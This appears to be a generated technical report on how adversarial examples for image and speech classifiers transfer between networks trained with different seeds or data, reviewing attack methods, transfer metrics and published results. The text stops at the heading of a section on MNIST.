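# Transfer of adversarial examples between networks of the same architecture trained with different seeds or data

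## What does it mean for an attack to transfer between two trainings of the same network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Usually it is a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a few brightness levels, so a person sees no difference. Many adversarial examples also fool networks that the attacker never worked on. This property is called transferability, and Szegedy and colleagues reported it in their 2013 description of adversarial examples in neural networks.

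This report covers transfer between two networks that have the same architecture but were trained separately, with different random choices or different data. Much of the research on transfer instead concerns networks with different architectures, since an attacker often does not know the target's architecture. If two networks with the same architecture always failed on the same perturbed inputs, the cause would have to be something they share, which could be the data, the architecture or the training recipe. If they never failed on the same inputs, each weakness would be an accident of one training run. Published results fall between these extremes, and interpreting them requires knowing what differed between the two trainings and which failures the experimenters counted.

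### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers θ, called weights. It takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. Training uses the gradient of a loss L(θ, x, y) with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. For each pixel, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply.

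The perturbation budget ε limits how far it may move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The max norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, every value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes), so their ε values are not directly comparable with max-norm ones.

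Small budgets suffice because many small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The growth is proportional to the number of inputs, although no input moves by more than ε. Changes of the same size with random signs tend to cancel, and their expected contribution to the sum is zero. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so if all weights have equal size, the aligned perturbation shifts the sum about 55 times (the square root of n) as far as random signs typically do.

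The simplest attack applies this idea to a whole network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM is a single-step attack designed for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the attack does not search for the smallest perturbation that works.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative attack. It takes many steps of a smaller size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it:

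xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π replaces an image with the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an early version without the random start, called the basic iterative method. It takes 20 steps of one brightness level each when the budget is 16 levels.

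A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the source network assign a wrong label. The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues was of this kind. The resulting examples tend to lie just beyond the source network's decision boundary, the surface at which the label changes. A second network whose boundary is slightly further out will still label them correctly, so there is reason to expect these attacks to transfer less well than attacks that use all of a fixed perturbation budget.

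All the attacks so far can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs a chosen wrong label t. The single-step version subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss for t, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)), to make t more probable. Kurakin and colleagues often chose the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image.

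### What differs between two trainings

A seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices of a training run. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it fixed the starting weights, the selection of training examples for each step, and the dropout masks, which switch off random parts of the network during training. In many recipes it also fixes data augmentation, the random cropping and mirroring of training images. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because low-level software for graphics processors does not always repeat a calculation exactly, in order to run faster. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation and found that forcing exact repetition reduced speed by roughly 15%.

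Two trainings of one architecture can thus differ by more or by less. In increasing order of difference, the main cases are:

1. the same starting weights and the same data, with the examples in another order;
2. new starting weights, with the same data;
3. data that overlap, as when each network gets its own random sample from one collection;
4. disjoint data, with no training example in common.

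The first two cases are seed-only pairs, and the last is a disjoint-data pair. Summers and Dinneen found that, for the random choices, the trained networks do not differ more with each step down this list.

Their main test used a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained 100 networks while varying one source of randomness and holding the others constant, then repeated this for other sources and for combinations, training 700 networks in all. The networks reached about 90% accuracy. On average, two networks gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of examples varied, 10.7% when only the augmentation varied, 10.5% when only the processor software introduced randomness, and 10.7% when everything varied. Two networks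 that are each wrong on 10% of the images can disagree on at most about 20% of them, and only if they have no errors in common.

Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training. They changed a single starting weight by the smallest representable amount, on the order of 10⁻¹⁰, and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, one such network had 41.27% accuracy, compared with 30.85% for the original. Both ended near 90%, but across 100 networks with one-bit changes, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of test images, as much as if their starting weights had been entirely different. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all causes the same divergence. The pattern held for other image networks, for the much larger ImageNet collection (20.6% disagreement after a one-bit change, 20.7% with all sources varying) and for a small language model. It did not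 hold for linear models, whose predictions stayed the same. It held only partly for the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 0.30% disagreement after a one-bit change and 0.56% with all sources varying.

Later work confirms the sensitivity and narrows down when it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other randomness and disturbed one copy of a network once, at a chosen moment. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same disturbance after only 0.5% of the training had much less effect. Renumbering the neurons to match the two copies did not remove the difference, which suggests that the networks compute different functions rather than the same function with its neurons reordered. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that when they switched randomness on after 50 of 500 passes,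 accuracy varied almost as much as when it was present from the start. The two results are compatible, since continuing noise can change the course of training at many points, not just one.

On ordinary test images, two networks trained on different data are only somewhat less alike than two trained on the same data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that differed only in the order of the training data, only in starting weights, only in the data itself, or in both data and starting weights. Where the data differed, each network in the pair was trained on a separate half of the training set. These pairs typically disagreed on a share of test images between 1 and 1.1 times their test error. For pairs trained on the same data, the share was between about 0.75 and 1 times the test error.

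*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) gives only weak evidence that networks trained on different samples are themselves very different. Across five tasks, drawing a new sample of the data changed measured performance more than anything else, while new starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as a new order of examples. But the resampling changed the test set along with the training set, and the limited size of the test set accounts for most of the variation.

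None of these experiments involved an attack, and similar behaviour on clean images does not guarantee similar behaviour on perturbed ones. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how much networks vary in certified robustness, meaning robustness that a computer program can prove, and found a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds. Picard had earlier found a standard deviation of 0.1% in the ordinary accuracy of an ImageNet network over 50 seeds. These figures show that networks trained with different seeds can differ greatly even when their accuracy is similar. But a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists, so whether two networks share adversarial examples has to be measured directly.

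### Four ways to count

Let F be the source network, on which the attacker computes the example, and G the target network, on which someone then tries it. Write A(x) for the example computed on F from an image x with true label y. The transfer rate is a conditional probability:

transfer rate = P[ G(A(x)) ≠ y, given that F(A(x)) ≠ y ]

In words, it is the fraction of examples fooling the source that also fool the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this ratio the fooling rate and describe it as the most popular metric. Studies differ in which images they count. Kurakin and colleagues counted only images that the source classified correctly before the attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis that also covers transfer, counts only those that both networks classified correctly.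 It argues for a conditional probability because the joint probability that both networks fail, taken over all images, would also depend on how accurate the networks are and how well the attack works on the source, so figures from different settings would not be comparable.

Transferred error drops the condition:

transferred error = P[ G(A(x)) ≠ y ]

Transfer can be measured as the target's error on all perturbed images, including those that failed to fool the source. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, uses a similar success rate. An attacker who sends out every image without checking it first would care about this number.

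For a targeted attack, with Aₜ(x) the example computed to produce label t, both networks must give the chosen label:

targeted transfer rate = P[ G(Aₜ(x)) = t, given that F(Aₜ(x)) = t ]

This is a much harder test. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that most attacks between different systems had a targeted success rate of nearly 0% at a budget of 4/255.

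Transferred share compares the damage from a transferred attack with the damage from an own-network attack, one computed on the target itself:

transferred share = (transferred error − clean error) ÷ (own-network error − clean error)

All three errors are measured on the target. A share of 0 means that the transferred attack does no harm beyond the target's ordinary mistakes, and a share of 1 means that it does as much harm as an attack made with full access. Transferred share is a normalisation calculated here from published error rates; the studies themselves do not report it. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, dividing transferred success by own-network success without subtracting clean error. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes another similar ratio, due to Liang and colleagues, that uses losses instead of errors.

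Measures of transfer can differ widely, as this invented example shows. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images with a single-step attack computed on the source network. The attack makes the source misclassify 400 images that it had classified correctly. The target misclassifies 280 of those 400 and 80 of the other 600. Before the attack, the target misclassified 60 images, and it still misclassifies all of them afterwards. The same kind of attack computed on the target itself makes the target misclassify 460 images. A second, targeted attack makes the source assign the attacker's chosen label to 300 images, and the target assigns the chosen label to 30 of those.

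| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 280 ÷ 400 | 70% |
| Transferred error | (280 + 80) ÷ 1,000 | 36% |
| Targeted transfer rate | 30 ÷ 300 | 10% |
| Transferred share | (36 − 6) ÷ (46 − 6) | 75% |

Transfer between these two networks is 10% if measured by transferred error and 75% if measured by transfer rate. Transferred error is low here mainly because the attack was weak at the source, where it fooled only 400 images. The transfer rate doesn't account for that weakness because it is calculated only over the images that fooled the source network.

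The error rate on perturbed images can also be higher than the transfer rate. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with different starting weights and orders of examples. With an iterative attack towards the least likely label, the transfer rate from the first copy to the second was 13%, but the second copy misclassified 32% of all the perturbed images. An ordinary Inception v3 in the same study misclassified about 22% of clean images, so most of that 32% was not due to the attack. The second copy's error was 99% when it was attacked directly. Subtracting the clean error from both the 32% and the 99%, then dividing the first result by the second, gives a transferred share of 13%.

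The choice of denominator matters just as much when we measure how often two networks make the same mistake. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares two different kinds of model, a deep network and a simple linear classifier. The linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network on 54.6% of the examples that fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of the examples that both got wrong.

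### What a transfer figure needs beside it

A target makes mistakes even without an attack, so readers first need to know its clean error. Some studies exclude these mistakes instead of reporting them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measures success only over images that the target classified correctly before the attack. In the invented example, that would give a success rate of 300 out of 940, or 32%. Wang and colleagues go further and keep only inputs that every system under comparison classified correctly.

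The second comparison is with random noise of equal size. For a max-norm attack, the noise should move every pixel up or down at random by the full budget, so that it differs from the attack only in direction. If the target errs nearly as often on the noisy images as on the attacked ones, the attack has merely damaged the picture. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust untargeted results at the common budget of 16/255, where distortion alone may lower the accuracy of many networks that share no weakness. They prefer 4/255. The difference was clear in *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), a study of networks that classify recordings of brain activity. The transferred attack lowered the targets' accuracy by 18.69 percentage points on average, while Gaussian noise lowered it by 0.30.

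The third is the target's error under its own-network attack, which shows how much error the attack can cause when it doesn't have to transfer. In a table of ImageNet results in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the own-network attack caused more errors than the transferred one in every case. Inception v3, for instance, erred on 80.0% of images under the own-network attack and on 42.6% under one computed on the related Inception v4. Without the own-network error, a low transferred error could mean either that the two networks have different weaknesses or that the target resists attacks of every kind.

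This upper reference depends on the attack used to measure it. In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, FGSM produced errors of about 63% to 69% on the network it was computed on, while the iterative least-likely-label attack exceeded 99%. A share is therefore meaningful only if both error rates come from the same attack with the same budget. If an iterative attack raised the invented target's own-network error from 46% to 96%, and the transferred error still came from the single-step attack, the share would fall from 75% to 33% even though neither network had changed.

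## How often do adversarial examples transfer when only the random seed differs?

When two image networks differ only in their random seed, between about one in eight and nearly all of the adversarial examples computed on one also fool the other. The rate depends heavily on the attack and on how the networks were trained. The most detailed measurements date from 2016 and 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest. A 2022 measurement adds a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

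### Two copies of Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues compared their two copies of Inception v3 with two similar networks. One was Inception v4, a later network of the same family. The other was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, the operation applied to each layer's weighted sums. The usual function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero, while the variant's function, ELU, maps them onto a smooth curve that levels off at a fixed negative value. The team trained all four networks from scratch until accuracy stopped rising.

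For each attack, they perturbed 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet test images by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The transfer rates in the table below exclude images that the source misclassified before the attack. Where the two copies gave different results as sources, the table gives a range.

| Attack | Transfer rate to the other copy | Transfer rate to the ELU variant | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Other copy's error | Own-network error | Transferred share |
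|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56–58% | 58–59% | 47–51% | 52% | 65–66% | 68–70% |
| Basic iterative | 41–46% | 40–45% | 30–33% | 50–51% | 78–79% | 50–51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 13–15% | 13% | 9–10% | 32–35% | 99–100% | 13–17% |

The attacks that were most effective against the source transferred worst. More than half of FGSM's successful examples also fooled the other copy, compared with at most 15% for the least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit by adapting the perturbation to the source's particular weights over many steps, but they did not test this explanation. The least-likely-class attack aims for one chosen label, but they counted any wrong label on the second copy as a success, so its targeted transfer rate was at most 13–15%.

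FGSM and the basic iterative attack both caused an error of 50–52% on the other copy when the attacker sent out every image without checking whether it fooled the source. The iterative attack fooled the source on more images, but a smaller fraction of those transferred, which cancelled out the gain.

The two attacks did differ in how badly they affected the second copy's predictions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so researchers often also count an answer as correct if the true label is among the five the network ranks as most probable. By this measure, the second copy's error was 28–29% under transferred FGSM and 17–19% under the transferred basic iterative attack, compared with 6% on clean images. The iterative attack often moved the true label out of first place but left it in the top five.

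The transferred shares in the table assume a clean error of 22%, which Kurakin and colleagues measured on the full set of 50,000 validation images. Their 1,000 images were probably somewhat harder. With the second copy as the source, the least-likely-class attack made the first copy misclassify 15% of the images counted in the transfer rate but 35% of all images. Both figures can be right only if the transfer rate leaves out nearly a quarter of the sample, even if the first copy misclassified every image left out. The source had misclassified almost all of these images before the attack. With a clean error of 25%, the shares would be 66–68% for FGSM, 47–48% for the basic iterative attack and 9–13% for the least-likely-class attack. The ranking of the three attacks therefore stays the same, but the share for the least-likely-class attack is only a rough estimate.

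Transfer also depended on the distortion budget. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled it from 8 to 16 levels, the number of examples that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, because the attack had already defeated the source at 8 levels. The number that also fooled the other copy rose by more than 20%.

Having exactly the same architecture hardly helped the attacker. Transfer rates to the ELU variant were within two percentage points of those between the copies, and each FGSM rate has a sampling error of about 2.4 points because it is based on only about 430 images. Transfer to Inception v4 was 4 to 13 points lower, but part of that gap reflects v4's greater resistance in general, since its error under FGSM and basic iterative attacks computed on itself was also lower than the v3 copies' error under their own. For all three attacks, examples computed on v4 fooled the v3 copies more often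 than examples computed on those copies fooled v4.

### A later measurement with a stronger attack

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, found much higher transfer between copies, using an iterative attack and half the budget. They used transfer as a measure of how similar two ImageNet networks A and B are. For each pair they took the images that both networks classify correctly, attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and tried the results on the other. The similarity score is a logarithm:

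similarity(A, B) = log(100 × average of the two fractions of images misclassified after transfer)

If the two networks were identical and the attack always succeeded, the measure would equal log 100, or about 4.6. PGD fools an ordinary source network on nearly every image, so the fraction inside the logarithm is close to a transfer rate.

Copies of ResNet-50 with different starting weights scored 4.23 on average, and copies of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, scored 4.21. Converted back from logarithms, these are about 69% and 67%. When the learning rate or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also differed, the figures were 57% for ResNet-50 and 68% for ViT-S. Larger changes to the training recipe, such as different data augmentation or training partly without labels, lowered them to 26% and 31%. The average over 69 different architectures was 15%. These percentages are somewhat too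 low where pairs vary widely, because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to small values. This affects the 15% figure most.

The basic iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues had reached only 41–46% at twice this budget. The difference in counting cannot explain the gap, because Kurakin and colleagues included images that the target would have misclassified anyway, which should have raised their rates. The two experiments used different networks, training recipes and numbers of attack steps, and neither isolates the effect of each. But the later result shows that iterative attacks do not always transfer badly between copies, even on ImageNet.

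The two experiments' results on architecture also seem to conflict, since the ELU variant was as easy to fool as a true copy, while Hwang and colleagues found a drop from nearly 70% to 15%. The size of the architectural change probably explains most of the difference. Replacing one activation function leaves the rest of Inception v3 in place, whereas the 69 architectures include convolutional networks, transformers and other designs. They also differ in training recipes, so the drop to 15% doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

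### Ordinary and adversarially trained copies

Transfer between copies can be nearly complete on a smaller problem. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 while studying adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. They chose pairs with the same architecture, or with versions of it that differed only in width, because they expected such pairs to be the worst case for transfer. Their training method looks for weights that keep the loss low even under attack:

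minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Each training step runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts them to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, PGD took seven steps of two brightness levels each and could change a pixel by at most eight levels in total. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues trained other networks on FGSM examples and on ordinary images. They used a narrow ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, and trained an independent copy of each network from different starting weights.

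The next table gives the results of a seven-step PGD attack at the same budget. The attack was computed on the tested network in the own-network column and on that network's copy in the next column.

| Network and training | Clean error | Own-network error | Error under the copy's attack | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 7.3% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 94% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 4.8% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 105% |
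| Narrow, trained on FGSM examples | 12.6% | 100.0% | 59.7% | 54% |
| Wide, trained on FGSM examples | 9.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Narrow, trained on PGD examples | 20.6% | 52.9% | 42.3% | 67% |
| Wide, trained on PGD examples | 12.7% | 50.0% | 35.8% | 62% |

For ordinary networks, attacks computed on a copy worked about as well as attacks computed on the target itself. The wide network made more errors under the attack computed on its copy than under the one computed on itself, which gives a transferred share above 100%. This is possible because a short attack does not find every weakness of the network it is computed on, so a network's error under its own attack is not an upper limit.

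The attacks also ranked in the opposite order from Inception v3. Transferred FGSM caused error rates of 67.1% on the narrow ordinary network and 78.7% on the wide one. Transferred PGD caused higher error rates on both networks, higher even than FGSM computed on the target itself, which caused 72.5% and 67.3%.

Adversarial training made transferred attacks much less harmful. The wide PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack computed on the network itself and to 64.2% under an attack from a PGD-trained copy, so the transferred attack caused 62% as much accuracy loss as the direct one. An attack from a copy with ordinary training lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, about 3% of the direct attack's effect, even though that copy had the same architecture and training images. This second pair is not a seed-only pair, because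 the training methods differ.

In the other direction, from a PGD-trained source to an ordinary target, transfer was weak but not negligible. The adversarial examples lowered the narrow target's accuracy from 92.7% to 71.8% and the wide target's from 95.2% to 79.7%.

PGD-trained copies may have as much in common as ordinary ones despite the smaller share. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance at a budget of 8/255, so a perturbation that only roughly fits the target can still succeed. The PGD-trained networks were trained to resist this same budget, so a perturbation that is slightly off is much more likely to fail.

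Mądry and colleagues concluded that greater capacity, in this case wider layers, reduces transfer. Among the PGD-trained copies, total error under transferred attacks did fall with width, from 42.3% to 35.8%, but clean error fell more, from 20.6% to 12.7%. The extra error that the transferred attack caused rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.1 percentage points, while the transferred share fell from 67% to 62%. For ordinary copies, total error under transferred attacks rose with width. The benefit of width is clearer when the source stays the same and only the target becomes wider. Under PGD attacks from the narrow ordinary source, the wide ordinary network kept 10.9% accuracy, compared with 6.6% for the narrow one. Attacks from the wide source were stronger and left the narrow ordinary target with only 1.4% accuracy, so a difference in width did not protect the target.

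The choice of loss function also affected transfer. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss. This attack left 46.8% accuracy when computed on the wide PGD-trained network itself, which made it slightly stronger than seven-step PGD. It left 78.7% when computed on the copy, a transferred share of only 21%. As in the Inception v3 experiment, the attack that was stronger on the network used to compute it transferred less well.

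Longer attacks gave a similar result on MNIST, where the perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a PGD-trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy. One run of 40 PGD steps reduced accuracy to 93.2% when computed on the network itself and to 96.0% when computed on its copy. With 100 steps and 20 random starting points, accuracy fell to 89.3% under the network's own attack but only to 95.7% under the copy's. The share of the accuracy loss that transferred dropped from 50% to 33% because the extra computation mostly found weaknesses particular to the source network. FGSM was less specific to the source network, leaving 95.6% accuracy when computed on the network itself, 96.8% when computed on the copy and 95.4% when computed on a network with a different convolutional architecture.

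On CIFAR-10, narrow copies trained on FGSM examples classified 90.7% of each other's FGSM examples correctly, compared with 87.4% of clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the result is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The CIFAR-10 results show that separately trained copies can do this with each other's perturbations. Their errors under PGD show that this didn't protect them against attacks in general.

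### Do adversarially trained networks resemble each other more?

Mądry and colleagues examined two PGD-trained MNIST networks that differed only in their starting weights. In both, the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for a pixel value x, where α and β are constants. Its output is zero for every pixel below a threshold, so a perturbation of size ε cannot change the output for pixels more than ε below that threshold. The two networks also had similar biases towards certain classes in their last layer. Ordinary training produced no such pattern. Adversarial training led both networks to the same solution, at least on a task this simple.

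The resemblance can extend to networks with different architectures. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared networks using image inversion, which changes an image of one class until a network's internal representation of it (the activity in one of its layers) is close to that of an image from another class. The changed image then contains the features this network uses, without others that merely tend to occur alongside them. If a second network represents the changed image in the same way, the two probably use similar features. They found that ordinary networks with different architectures were less alike than earlier comparisons had suggested, and that similarity increased with adversarial robustness.

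*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports this on CIFAR-10. It compares two types of ResNet and two of VGG, each trained with two seeds, and measures how far two networks are insensitive to the same changes to an image. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures scored highly on this measure.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found limits to this claim when they repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three image collections. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in all three collections. On ordinary images, representations became more similar on the full ImageNet but showed no consistent trend on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks' labels for ordinary images matched less often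 as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining only that layer made the predictions more alike. Robust networks can therefore use similar features and still assign different labels, so similar features do not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, measured transfer directly. They obtained 36 ImageNet architectures, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer test, they used four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as targets. The attack was momentum integrated gradients, an iterative method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and carries part of each step over into the next. They applied it to 2,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used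 in the adversarial training.

Adversarially trained targets kept an average accuracy of 13.2% against adversarially trained sources and 48.1% against ordinary ones. Ordinary targets kept 26.6% and 32.9% respectively. Awad and colleagues emphasise the gap between 13.2% and 32.9%, which suggests that robust networks are unusually vulnerable to attacks from other robust networks. Part of this gap existed before any attack, because the adversarially trained targets averaged only about 64% on clean images and the ordinary ones about 78%. The drops from clean accuracy were much closer, at 51 percentage points for the adversarially trained targets and 45 for the ordinary ones.

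None of these pairs differs only in seed, and the closest are a smaller and a larger network of the same family. Attacks transferred better when both networks had adversarial training than when both had ordinary training. Between two DenseNets, the target's accuracy fell to 8.5% with ordinary training and 6.9% with adversarial training. Between two vision transformers, the figures were 33.9% and 6.9%. Across families, a large vision transformer kept 53.1% accuracy against attacks made on a DenseNet with ordinary training and 21.5% with adversarial training. Awad and colleagues used maps of the pixels that most influenced a network's output to infer that adversarially trained networks rely more on whole parts of an object, such as a bird's head or legs, and less on texture. They argue that networks share these features more widely, so attacks on them transfer better.

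The lower transfer rates between PGD-trained copies on CIFAR-10 do not contradict this, because the attack budgets differed. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks at the budget used in training, where the targets still resisted many perturbations. Awad and colleagues used a much larger budget for their transfer attacks. At 5/255, less than a third of that budget, PGD computed directly on their adversarially trained networks already reduced most of them to between 5% and 13% accuracy.

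### Speech recognition

Some speech recognition networks show no transfer of targeted adversarial examples, a stricter test in which both networks must produce the attacker's chosen words. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues found a targeted transfer rate of 0% on DeepSpeech, a system with millions of weights. Earlier work had found that targeted examples did not transfer even between systems with the same architecture, training data, settings and random seed. Such systems differ less than two networks trained with different seeds, since only effects such as processor software not repeating calculations exactly can separate them.

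Removing or replacing parts of DeepSpeech did not change the 0%, so Abdullah and colleagues built a much simpler recogniser. It had about 250,000 weights and recognised the spoken numbers one to nine in one-second recordings. They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed. The copies averaged 95% accuracy and agreed on 92% of recordings. For each recording x and each wrong number t, the attack searched for a perturbation δ that minimised

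‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, t)

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The first term favours small perturbations, but there was no fixed budget. Abdullah and colleagues kept only examples that the source assigned to the chosen number with more than 99% confidence, 4,050 in all. On average, 42% of them produced the same number on another copy.

They then changed one part of the recogniser or its task at a time and retrained five copies:

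| Change to the recogniser or task | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed sound filters | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character for each short stretch of sound | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four numbers instead of one | 4% |

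A recurrent layer processes sound in order and carries information from one moment to the next. The fixed filters summarise which pitches are present in each short stretch, and Abdullah and colleagues think they help block transfer by smoothing the input. The form of the output had the largest effect on transfer. When a network assigns a character to each stretch, an attack works only if the network outputs the attacker's chosen character for nearly every stretch. Otherwise the result is a different word. When the network only had to choose one label for the whole recording, as an image classifier does for an image, almost every attack transferred.

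Longer phrases may be so much harder to transfer because every word in them has to transfer. If each number transferred with a probability of 42%, independently of the others, all four would transfer in 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of cases. The measured rate was 4%. For a 15-word sentence, roughly the English average, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Real errors are not independent, and real systems have far larger vocabularies, but one would still expect a rate near zero even if copies shared much of their weakness on single words.

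Other researchers doubt that the failure is general. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples in the earlier work may have been too specific to the DeepSpeech network they were computed on, and that examples made robust to noise transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues gave a similar overfitting explanation for images. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) points out that the near-zero rates came from an older recurrent design and might not hold for newer ones.

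Untargeted attacks on newer systems transfer, at least between networks with a common origin. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed nearly inaudible perturbations on public speech models and played the results to versions further trained on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the length of the correct text, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. This shows that speech recognition does not resist transfer in general. It is still compatible with the 0% for DeepSpeech, because these networks started from the same trained weights, which made them much more closely related than two copies trained from scratch, and because the attacker needed only to spoil the transcript, not to control it.

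### Published rates for separately trained copies

The rates in this table are not directly comparable because they use different measures and budgets. All the pairs differ only in seed, except the speech recognisers, which also shared a seed.

| Setting | Attack | Budget | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016: Inception v3, ImageNet | FGSM | 16/255 | Transfer rate | 56–58% |
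| Same networks | Basic iterative | 16/255 | Transfer rate | 41–46% |
| Same networks | Iterative least-likely-class | 16/255 | Transfer rate, any wrong label | 13–15% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017: narrow and wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 7-step PGD | 8/255 | Transferred error | 93.4% and 100% |
| Same architectures, PGD training | 7-step PGD | 8/255 | Transferred error | 42.3% and 35.8% |
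| Convolutional network, MNIST, PGD training | 40-step PGD | 0.3 of the brightness range | Transferred error | 4.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2022: ResNet-50 and ViT-S, ImageNet | 50-step PGD | 8/255 | Error on images that both classify correctly | about 69% and 67% |
| Abdullah and colleagues: recogniser for single spoken numbers | Targeted optimisation | No fixed limit | Targeted transfer rate | 42% |
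| Same design, four-number sequences | Targeted optimisation | No fixed limit | Targeted transfer rate | 4% |

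## Do adversarial examples still transfer when the two networks share no training data?

Adversarial examples transfer between networks that share no training images, and they do far more damage than random noise of the same size. They usually transfer less well than they do between networks trained on the same images. In the most direct comparison, on three kinds of medical image, attacks made using a source network trained on different images from the target's did about 43% to 71% as much damage as attacks made using one trained on the same images.

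Two networks that differ only in their random seed learn from the same images, so a weakness they share could come from those particular images. Any finite training set contains accidental patterns, such as a stray mark that appears mostly on sevens, and both networks could learn the same pattern and then fail in the same way. If this were the only cause of transfer, adversarial examples would stop transferring once the second network was trained on different images of the same kind.

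### Two halves of MNIST

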